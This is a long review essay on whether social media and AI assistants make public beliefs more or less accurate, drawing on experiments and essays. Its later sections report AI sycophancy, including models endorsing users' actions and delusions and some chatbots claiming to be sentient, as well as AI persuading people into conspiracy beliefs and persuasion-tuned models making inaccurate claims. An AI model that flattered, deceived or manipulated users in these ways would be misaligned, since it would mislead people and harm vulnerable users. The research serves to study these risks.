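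Allcott and colleagues cite research showing that most political content on social media comes from major news outlets and that only a small share of users see significant amounts of false content. This is evidence against the claim that false stories reach and persuade a large part of the public. Leaving Facebook did appear to reduce belief in a few false stories, though, so social media may have misled some users.

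In a rabbit hole, recommendations lead an ordinary viewer step by step to extreme material. In 2023 Annie Chen, Nyhan and colleagues reported that, in a sample of Americans who used YouTube in 2020, views of extremist channels came mostly from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links from other sites. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, so the result may not hold for earlier years. X's feed had a lasting effect on whom people followed, which is another reason for caution.

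### Did social media change people's views or reveal them?

If the popular accounts are too strong, something else has to explain why public debate seems so much worse. In an October 2025 essay, republished by Public Seminar as *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), the philosopher Dan Williams says he thinks open access is responsible and that people wrongly blame ranking algorithms.

For most of history, Williams argues, a small elite decided what newspapers and broadcasters carried. This kept most people from being heard and from hearing views the elite rejected. Social media removed the gatekeepers, so anyone could supply what audiences wanted. Much of what they wanted was false or bigoted, because most people have little reason to think carefully about politics. Williams cites research by Joseph Uscinski and others, who found that belief in conspiracy theories is no more common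 than it used to be. Educated people see more of it online and assume the platforms created it.

Williams explains the success of right-wing populism in the same way. On immigration and crime, politicians in many Western countries are much more liberal than voters. He cites Laurenz Guenther's finding that the gap between the average European voter and the average member of parliament is as wide as the gap between conservative and socialist members. Once people could see how many others shared their views, those views became respectable. Williams accepts that algorithms make popular content worse than it would otherwise be, but thinks that if everyone were a sober political scientist, social media would be sober under any algorithm.

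Others who stress the loss of gatekeepers draw different conclusions. Brian Klaas thinks that fragmented media and algorithms designed to increase engagement dupe voters with bad information. Martin Gurri thinks that the public rebelled because it could finally see how often elites failed. Williams thinks that voters were mostly not duped and that the danger lies in what they wanted.

Nathan Witkin had already replied to Williams's earlier essay, *The Case Against Social Media is Weaker Than You Think*, with *The Case Against Social Media Is Stronger Than You Think*. Witkin holds that critics have "if anything" understated the damage to knowledge and politics. Another essay on Williams's site, *Let's not bring back the gatekeepers* (2025), questions the link between social media and populism that Williams set out to explain. It describes the evidence for that link as mainly a coincidence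 in timing, plus the fact that populists do well online. That is too dismissive of the European studies of mobile internet. But those studies cannot separate Williams's explanation from its rivals, because a new phone network gave people open access and ranked feeds at the same time.

Better evidence comes from experiments that change the feed but not what people can access. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that X's ranking moved opinions to the right among people who could already read whatever they liked. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) report that reranking posts can shift polarization. Open access alone does not explain these effects. Nature Asia adds that X's algorithm demoted traditional news outlets, which is a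 form of gatekeeping.

Williams's other claim, that social media mostly reveals views people already hold, also looks too strong. The spread of VKontakte increased the number of people with extreme xenophobic views. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* found that paying users of X to unfollow such influencers improved the users' feelings towards the other party by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. The old gatekeepers would presumably have kept many of these influencers out. Williams may therefore be right that open access did much of the damage, but wrong that it left most people's attitudes unchanged.

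The dispute affects how we explain the optimists' mistake. If ranking was the main cause, they failed to foresee a change in the product. If Williams is right, Benkler described the product accurately, including how much cheaper it would make reaching an audience, but misjudged what millions of new speakers and readers would want from it.

### How the early forecasts did

| Forecast | Verdict | Main reason |
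|---|---|---|
| Larger social networks raise trust (2004) | Failed | Most studies link digital media to lower trust |
| The internet advances tolerance (2008) | Failed, as most of the experts expected | More hate and xenophobia in most studies |
| Social media are poorly suited to risky protest (Gladwell, 2010) | Mostly failed | VKontakte increased protests in Russia |
| Technology can help citizens challenge autocrats (Diamond, 2010) | Held in part | Protest grew, but governments use the same tools |
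| Civic involvement rises substantially (2004) | Held in part | Clear gains online; no detectable effect on American turnout in 2020 |
| Groups of zealots solidify and grow (2004) | Probably held | Social media helped people to organise hate crimes |
| People filter out opposing views, and politics polarizes (2004) | First half mostly failed; second half disputed | News diets widened; experiments on polarization conflict |
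| The internet enhances intelligence (2010) | Cannot yet be scored | The experiments tested knowledge of news |

The filtering forecast is the hardest to judge. American politics did polarize, so the 32% who agreed with the forecast in 2004 can claim to have foreseen the outcome, but most of the evidence goes against the mechanism it proposed. The anonymous respondent who suspected that meeting opposing views is what polarizes people offered a better hypothesis to test, though experiments have still produced conflicting results on it.

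The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas may have come closest to predicting the overall pattern. NextDraft's *Like It or Not* quotes The Economist as saying that he suggested "years ago" that social media might destabilise authoritarian countries but would erode the public sphere in democracies. The reviewers found a similar pattern in 2022, though this account of his forecast is second-hand and does not give the year he made it.

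Nobody can yet say whether social media left any country as a whole better or worse informed, because there is no version of that country without social media to compare it with. A large experiment may show whether the American results apply elsewhere. In *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) planned to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their use for two weeks, with data collection running through 2026. The outcomes they will measure include news knowledge and attitudes towards other groups. They also plan to ask academics and members of the public to predict the results, so they have kept their pilot data out of the public version of the plan.

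## The case that AI assistants will bring beliefs closer to the evidence

In early 2026, several writers who blame social media for the state of public debate argued that AI assistants would repair some of the damage. Most of them expect assistants to bring people's beliefs about reality closer to each other and to the evidence. They need evidence for both effects, because people can come to agree without becoming more accurate, as Lorenz and colleagues found in their experiment on crowds.

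### Converging and diverging media

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews sorts media by their effect on agreement. A diverging medium polarizes people's sense of reality, usually by giving them access to more varied accounts of the facts than they had before. A converging medium makes those accounts more alike and gives people more of a shared reality.

His classic example of a diverging medium is the printing press. It allowed Protestants in sixteenth-century Europe to spread their ideas on a scale earlier heretics could not manage. Drawing on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, he adds that it also let scholars notice contradictions by comparing texts that no twelfth-century monk could have read side by side. The Catholic Church could eventually print as much as the Lutherans did, but it could not hide the contradictions scholars had found.

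From the 1950s to the 1990s, the three national television networks in the United States covered the news in much the same way. All three relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and other official sources, and each had little to gain by being different because it had only two rivals rather than dozens. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time showed one of their newscasts.

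Matthews thinks AI assistants "seem to be a converging kind of media", and his main example comes from X. An immigration agent had shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and people were arguing about whether she had tried to run him over. Some of them asked Grok, the assistant built by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answered that she had not, and in another reply that the agent was not justified in using lethal force. Many of the conservatives Musk had drawn to the discussion were unhappy with these answers. Matthews says the leading models from other companies gave similar answers because developers train them all on very similar text. An assistant also behaves basically the same for everyone until a user gives it some context, whereas a social media feed differs between users from the start.

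This is one case, chosen by someone who had watched the video and agreed with Grok. Thomas Renault and colleagues studied 1.67 million requests in which users of X asked Grok or a rival, Perplexity, to check a claim. When both assistants rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, according to an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith, republished by Asia Times. In 13.6% of cases, one called the claim true and the other called it false. That is more disagreement than Matthews's account suggests, although people probably ask mostly about claims that are hard to settle. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched human fact-checkers' ratings 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched one another 64% of the time. In an experiment that Renault and colleagues ran with 1,592 Americans, reading the assistants' verdicts improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much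 as professional fact-checks have in other studies.

Smith expects convergence for a different reason. Democrats mostly talk about politics with other Democrats. An assistant is trained on text written by people in both parties, so talking to it exposes them to "something closer to the average of the country". If it persuades them at all, it moves them towards the middle.

### Why people might accept expert opinion from a machine

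Dan Williams, the philosopher who argued that social media did its damage by removing gatekeepers, published "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" on 3 March 2026. He expects AI to move opinion towards experts more than towards the middle. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him calling large language models a "technocratising force" that will "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that he compares them to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too large for citizens to understand from experience, and wanted expert bodies to assemble the facts and explain them.

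But many people stopped listening to experts some time ago. Williams gives two reasons, which Smith quotes at length, why they would accept the same opinions from a chatbot. First, an assistant can answer a person's particular question. It can go through the evidence on vaccines and autism, address her own reasons for doubt, and continue for as long as she likes without getting tired or frustrated. Second, an assistant conveys the experts' opinions politely and without what Williams calls "status threats". Human experts can be "biased, partisan, and simply annoying", and they often sound condescending when they try to educate the public.

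The columnist Richard Hanania (2026) suggests another reason, that trust carries over from everyday use. He recalls photographing a fluid dripping from his car and asking ChatGPT about it. ChatGPT asked some questions and told him it was a normal result of running the air conditioning. He thinks someone who relies on an assistant for her car, her diet and her holidays will find it hard to stop trusting it when she asks about politics.

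That trust may depend on the assistant seeming neutral. In an experiment from October 2026, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to replace people's economic misconceptions with the consensus view of academic economists. It persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. An assistant that often contradicts one party's supporters could come to seem biased even if it is right each time.

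Smith and Williams, who are usually grouped together, make different predictions about where beliefs will converge. Smith expects assistants to pull people towards the average view in their country, and Williams expects a pull towards the views of experts. The average view and the expert view differ widely on immigration and crime, as Williams has argued. Only Williams's prediction implies that beliefs will become more accurate, and only on questions where the experts are right.

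### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

The *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to test these ideas with data. He had earlier used survey data to show that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the survey as the Cooperative Election Study, which asks Americans about policy and politics, and dates his article on chatbots to 28 March 2026.

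A critical article in UnHerd (2026) by James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, describes the method. Burn-Murdoch created simulated users with language models. He used the survey answers to tell half of them what to believe, and gave the other half no such instruction. He then had the simulated users discuss a range of political subjects with the main chatbots, and calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average of its opening opinion (80%) and the chatbot's response (20%).

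Burn-Murdoch reports in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* that all the chatbots moved the simulated users away from the extremes. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, which pushed most users to the right but moderated conservative hardliners. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided conversations towards the centre-left by a similar amount. These results held after he allowed for the different politics of each chatbot's users, and also when the chatbot knew the user's leanings. The chatbots almost never agreed with claims about rigged elections or a link between vaccines and autism, which people who post on social media endorse more often than the public does.

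No humans took part in these conversations, so **the test measures what the models answered, not whether anyone changed their mind.** The weighting also makes moderation very hard to avoid. The final position is 0.8u + 0.2m, where u is the user's opening position and m is the chatbot's, so a chatbot can push hardliners outwards only by being more extreme than they are. On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), a hardliner at 9 ends at 7.4 if the chatbot replies from 1. If the chatbot flatters the hardliner and replies from 7, the hardliner ends at 8.6, which still counts as moderation.

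So the size of the effect comes from an assumption. Rosen-Birch says that Burn-Murdoch took the 20% from a study in *Science* of models instructed to persuade people, and that the study does not support a general shift of that size. He also objects that a conversation between two models has not been shown to predict how a person would respond. His complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is less fair, because Burn-Murdoch checked whether knowing the user's politics changed the result. The simulation did show that the chatbots, as they were in March 2026, gave hardliners answers more moderate than the hardliners' own views. The optimists' forecast depends on this being true.

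### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Better evidence about people comes from trials in which an AI argues with them, beginning with Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against it, while others discussed something unrelated. Among those who discussed the theory, belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. The paper's two experiments found effects of 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, far larger than the social media effects in the last section. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

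In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers had reported these problems themselves. The finding still looks sound. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted in September cover 2,044 believers instead of the 2,190 first reported, and the fall in belief is still about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

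The same three researchers then asked why it works. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), published in November, reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults who had each rated a conspiracy theory at least 50 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The average initial rating was above 80. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The second used the newer GPT-5.2 with 903 people.

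| Version of the conversation | Experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI argues against the belief with evidence | First | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | First | 11.6 |
| AI writes about half as much | First | 13.8 |
| Participants hear that it is a debate | First | 11.9 |
| Participants hear that the AI will try to change their minds | First | 9.1 |
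| AI has instructions to use no evidence or reasoning | First | 3.8 |
| AI argues against the belief with evidence | Second | 14.6 |
| AI sends a single tailored message | Second | 11.8 |
| AI discusses something unrelated | Second | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence made a clear difference. The first experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points, so the smaller differences in the table could be real or noise. In the second experiment, 23% of participants who started above 50 and had the full conversation finished below 50, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most participants therefore still believed their theory, but with less confidence.

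People who distrust AI also changed their minds. Costello and colleagues combined data from the second experiment and the two from 2024, covering 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale beforehand. Each extra point of trust added about 2 points to the effect. Among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average, belief still fell by 10.7 points more than in the control group. The reduction was 9.8 points for beliefs that people called very important to their view of the world, and 14.7 points for other beliefs.

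These results favour Williams's reason about evidence over the other one. Supplying relevant evidence mattered, while the AI's attempts to build rapport had no detectable connection with how much people changed their beliefs. Costello and colleagues suggest that humans "might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence". But the AI was never rude, even in the version described as a debate, so nobody has shown that good manners are unnecessary.

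Other trials have also found that talking to an AI reduces conspiracy beliefs. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the AI reduced these beliefs about as much when people thought they were talking to a human expert. A separate Dutch and German team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite people knowing that they are AI, not because of it. AI can also shift beliefs tied to hostility towards a group. *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, a trial with 1,224 Americans, found that people who had been unfavourable towards Jews became less so.

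*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the method on new conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, for which there was less settled evidence. The effect was smaller, at 0.38 standard deviations. When a second attempt followed two months later, treated participants were half as likely as others to believe conspiracy theories about it. An analysis of the conversations suggested that the AI had worked partly by encouraging caution and critical thinking, which fits less well with the idea that facts account for nearly all of the effect.

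The main difficulty in applying these trials to ordinary life is that the researchers told the AI to argue. Even the version meant only to inform had instructions to supply counterarguments. At home, a believer can ask for evidence that supports her theory, or never mention the theory. Batista and Griffiths tested an ordinary chatbot with no instructions to challenge anyone, and it made people surer of wrong guesses. AI persuasion can also spread falsehoods. Smith notes that in another large set of experiments, models persuaded people with large amounts of information that was often wrong.

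The participants were not typical either. They had signed up for paid online studies, and 56% had a degree, compared with 36% of American adults over 25. But they did not know when they enrolled that the subject was conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. The effect did not differ reliably by age, education or party. On this evidence, the difference between the participants and typical users seems to matter less than the difference between an AI instructed to debunk and an assistant without those instructions.

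### Assistants compared with search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test of ordinary assistants that had not been told to debunk anything. The American public broadcaster ran the test in July with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

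An answer counted as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the text and reached the right conclusion. On average the chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, said that a teacher whose students did as well with a search engine "would be ecstatic".

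NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines, using a looser standard. A chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

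This comparison did not measure what readers would have believed after using either tool. A search engine passed if one good link was on the page, even if nobody would click on it. A chatbot could pass with a warning that few people would reach. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and put its doubts about the source in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that questions like these are rare. Their rarity matters for estimating how often people encounter propaganda, but less for deciding which tool handles it better.

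The results may also depend on language and on the supply of good reporting. NPR asked its questions in English, and it cites a study in *Nature* which found that models answer more favourably about China's government when people ask in Chinese. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and others also found that adding fact-checking articles to a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. Assistants that do well today therefore draw on journalists' work, and will do worse if it disappears.

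### Why accuracy might pay

Forecasters need a reason to think that assistants will stay accurate, and the usual one is commercial. Social media companies earn money from attention, whereas AI companies "have an economic incentive to spread accurate information", as Eric Levitz writes in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026).

Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, gives the most specific version of this argument. He says that developers build first for businesses, because lawyers, bankers and consultants are their most important users and can't use a model that gets facts wrong. The public then benefits from the accuracy these customers demanded. Williams says that companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence to everyone, and that partisan or false answers would spoil the product, expose the companies to lawsuits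 and damage their reputations.

Business customers' demand for accuracy helps the public most where both want the same thing. A law firm has good reason to cancel its contract if it catches an assistant inventing court cases, but much less reason to notice a slanted answer about immigration. An AI company could also sell firms an accurate product while offering the public a more flattering one.

Hanania answers that companies can't easily separate the two. He doubts that anyone can build a model that excels at coding and reasoning but treats a partisan account on X as its best source, and he cites a failed attempt to make Grok "anti-woke". He also thinks that customers choose the most useful product, whatever its politics, and won't pay for slant. Conservative influencers once promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone" that turned out to be a rebranded Android normally sold for $119, and he says nobody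 uses the right-wing alternative to Amazon.

Hanania blames social media's failings on its users, most of whom he thinks are not very clever or not very interested in truth, yet he expects much the same people to reward accuracy when they choose an assistant. He can reply that they want accuracy about their cars and their health, and that accuracy about politics is a by-product. That is plausible as long as one model answers both kinds of question and few people switch because of its politics. He also argues that nobody sets out to be brainwashed. But partisan commentators succeed, as he concedes, by claiming to tell it like it is, and an assistant could be sold in the same way.

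### The optimists' own reservations

Sycophancy gives Matthews "the most pause", because an assistant that supports a user's delusions is telling that user something completely different from what it tells everyone else. He suspects that this happens to a minority of users, after very long conversations, and that the risk of paying large sums to people who were harmed is pushing companies to correct it. But he says that he does not know this, and that such cases may be more common than he thinks. Burn-Murdoch's check doesn't settle the matter, because telling a chatbot someone's politics is different from talking to it for months.

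Experts can also be wrong, and Hvylya's account of Williams's essay lists this among Williams's reservations, along with the risk that societies will lose diversity of thought. Smith grants in a footnote that an assistant could lead people to agree on something false. He cites research finding that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions, and he recalls that people in the 1950s found conformity stifling. He still welcomes a push towards consensus, because he thinks social media has gone too far the other way.

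Roper admires Williams's essay but worries about the companies that control AI models. Although newspapers had gatekeepers too, he thinks these companies have no interest in telling truths that challenge powerful people.

Matthews takes his own warning from television. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. Within a few years Smith could say the same things on air, because the mood of the country and the news organisations had changed. Viewers in 1961 shared a picture of reality, but the network had decided they should not hear a reporter who was right about one of the most important questions of the day.

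## The case that AI assistants will make public reasoning worse

The trials in which an AI talked people out of conspiracy theories worked because researchers had told it to argue for the truth. Pessimists expect ordinary use to go differently. An assistant may agree with whatever its user already thinks, or argue for whatever the company or campaign that controls it wants. Users may also accept its answers and stop working questions out for themselves. Any of these could make beliefs less accurate, even if assistants know far more than most people do.

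### What agreement does to people

The best-known experiments on sycophancy are about personal disputes rather than politics. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the writer of every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

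The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 people recalled a conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. The endorsing version was about as agreeable as leading commercial models. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, people thought less of advice when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

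The comparison is between an AI that approves and one that disapproves, without a neutral version or a group that didn't use AI, so the difference could come from the agreeable AI making people stubborn, the critical one making them humble, or both. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

In three experiments with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made attitudes on four political topics more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged people had the opposite effect (*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*). People saw the sycophantic chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased, which is a problem for Dan Williams's hope that people will accept unwelcome expert opinions from a polite machine. But the researchers had instructed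 these chatbots to flatter or to challenge. Standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, according to the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*.

Batista and Griffiths, whose number puzzle showed people growing surer of wrong guesses, also worked out what agreement should do to a perfectly rational user. Let h be a possible rule and p(h | d₀) the probability a user gives it after seeing the first example, d₀. Each user states a guess h\*, and users choose their guesses in proportion to these probabilities. The chatbot then picks a new example d₁ that fits the guess, and the user treats it as independent evidence. Averaged over users, the new probability of h is

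Σ_d₁ [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ_h′ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × Σ_h\* p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀) = p(h | d₀).

The sum in the denominator and the sum over h\* are the same, so they cancel, and the remaining terms add up to the original probability. Users therefore learn nothing as a group, even though each becomes more and more certain. Suppose that after the first example, users give the true rule a probability of 30% and a false one 70%. If this goes on long enough, about 30% of users become almost sure of the true rule and about 70% become almost sure of the false one. They all started with the same evidence and the same doubts, so in Matthews's terms an assistant like this would be a diverging medium.

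The best reply to this argument comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who did include a group without AI. They had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money, forecasting the stock market and supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking to a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without AI. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

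Extra sycophancy reduced the convergence but did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to drive people apart, and only 10% expected as much convergence as occurred. This is one experiment, and few of its tasks resemble political arguments, but it directly tested the pessimistic forecast that most of these researchers shared and found the opposite effect.

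These results probably differ from those of the number puzzle because the chatbot had more to contribute. In the puzzle it gave only examples, chosen to fit the guess. In most of the 30 decisions it could also supply facts and considerations that the person had missed, and Conlon and Schwardmann found more convergence when it stated more objective facts. If this explanation is right, agreement does the most harm when the assistant has little independent information, as in quarrels, where it hears only one side.

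The two teams also reached different conclusions about what users want. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic AI and concluded that companies have little reason to fix it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The first team compared approval with disapproval, while the second compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a fawning one. Both findings can be true, since people may like some flattery but dislike a lot of it.

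### How common are delusional conversations?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people get used to sycophancy and discount it. Simulations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) partly support this. Simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic became convinced of falsehoods much less often than naive ones, but still more often than users of a chatbot whose errors were unrelated to their beliefs.

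The worst real cases are "delusional spirals", in which a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together over many messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and about a fifth misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Many participants came from a support group or had appeared in news stories, and the researchers kept only logs that showed delusions. The logs can therefore be used to describe spirals but not to estimate how common they are.

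Three other sources do give rates, but they count different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's model Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of an American hospital system for patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use.

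| Source | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations where the AI confirmed delusions or supplied fabricated information | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Bergson and colleagues | Mental health patients whose notes record psychosis made worse by a chatbot | 0.013% |

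We can't infer cause from OpenAI's figure, because people had psychosis and mania before there were chatbots. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the figure amounts to about 560,000 people a week. The hospital figure, 28 patients out of 215,712, is probably too low, because it includes only cases where a clinician heard about the chatbot use and wrote it down. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. The raters thought that the chatbot had usually amplified symptoms, and that it had set them off in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

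Newer models do better on the conversations that went wrong, though not reliably. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts from real conversations with 18 harmed users and had a model judge the new replies. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, in 86.2% of replies. GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. About half of GPT-5.4's improvement is probably not progress, because GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original conversations, showed such behaviour in only 50.3% of replies when the team ran it again. The team had picked the conversations because the original replies were bad, so almost any new replies would look better.

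When the team added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This fits Matthews's suspicion that the trouble mostly comes after very long conversations, and means tests with a few short questions will miss much of it.

Optimists can fairly answer that something this rare won't change what a country believes, however terrible it is for the people involved, so milder cases matter more for public reasoning. Sharma and colleagues rated about 5% of conversations about society and culture as having at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. For beliefs, "moderate" includes the assistant endorsing a questionable claim or giving biased information. Although they measured only potential, and some of these conversations involve people handing over decisions rather than acquiring false beliefs, 5% is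 common enough to matter.

### Persuasion in any direction

An AI that can argue people out of false beliefs can presumably argue them into false beliefs too. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, posted in January 2026. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against the theory. A version without its safeguards raised belief when it argued for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against it. The standard version produced very similar results, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories. People also rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it.

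This weakens the simplest optimistic reading of the debunking trials, that evidence persuades people because it is true. People seem to respond to relevant, detailed claims, and most can't check them during a conversation.

The largest study of political persuasion supports the same conclusion. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain to find out what makes a model persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive, and better instructions as much as 27%. Using a bigger model or tailoring the arguments to the person made less difference. Filling the conversation with facts and evidence worked best.

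Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive made them less accurate. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly 30% of the claims it produced were inaccurate. One plausible reason is that a model that has to keep producing relevant facts runs short of true ones. A company or campaign that optimised a model to persuade would probably get a less truthful model, even if it didn't intend to lie.

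Talking with an AI can substantially shift opinions people already hold firmly, such as their views of election candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to talk with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 American presidential election, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters less than 2 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. These effects are bigger than the usual effects of television adverts. In all three countries, the models arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

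Two findings by Costello and colleagues support the optimists. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories, and a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the claims, reversed the new beliefs. So truth has an advantage when the developer insists on accuracy. If developers keep doing so, whether for business customers or to avoid lawsuits, AI assistants will mostly persuade people of accurate claims.

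The other reply is that all of these experiments recruited people to sit through a conversation with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Outside a study, a Trump voter has little reason to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that campaigns for Harris. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, people who thought ChatGPT was politically biased found it less persuasive, so an openly partisan assistant would probably be less persuasive than the AIs in these experiments. The case to worry about is a popular assistant with a slant that its users haven't noticed, because it would avoid both obstacles. Whether that happens depends on what a handful of companies decide to do.

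### Handing over judgment

An assistant could be accurate and neutral and still leave people worse at thinking for themselves. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt describe how this could happen. They say belief offloading occurs when a person comes to believe something because of what an AI produced, then reasons or acts on that belief, and the belief continues to guide what she thinks and does later.

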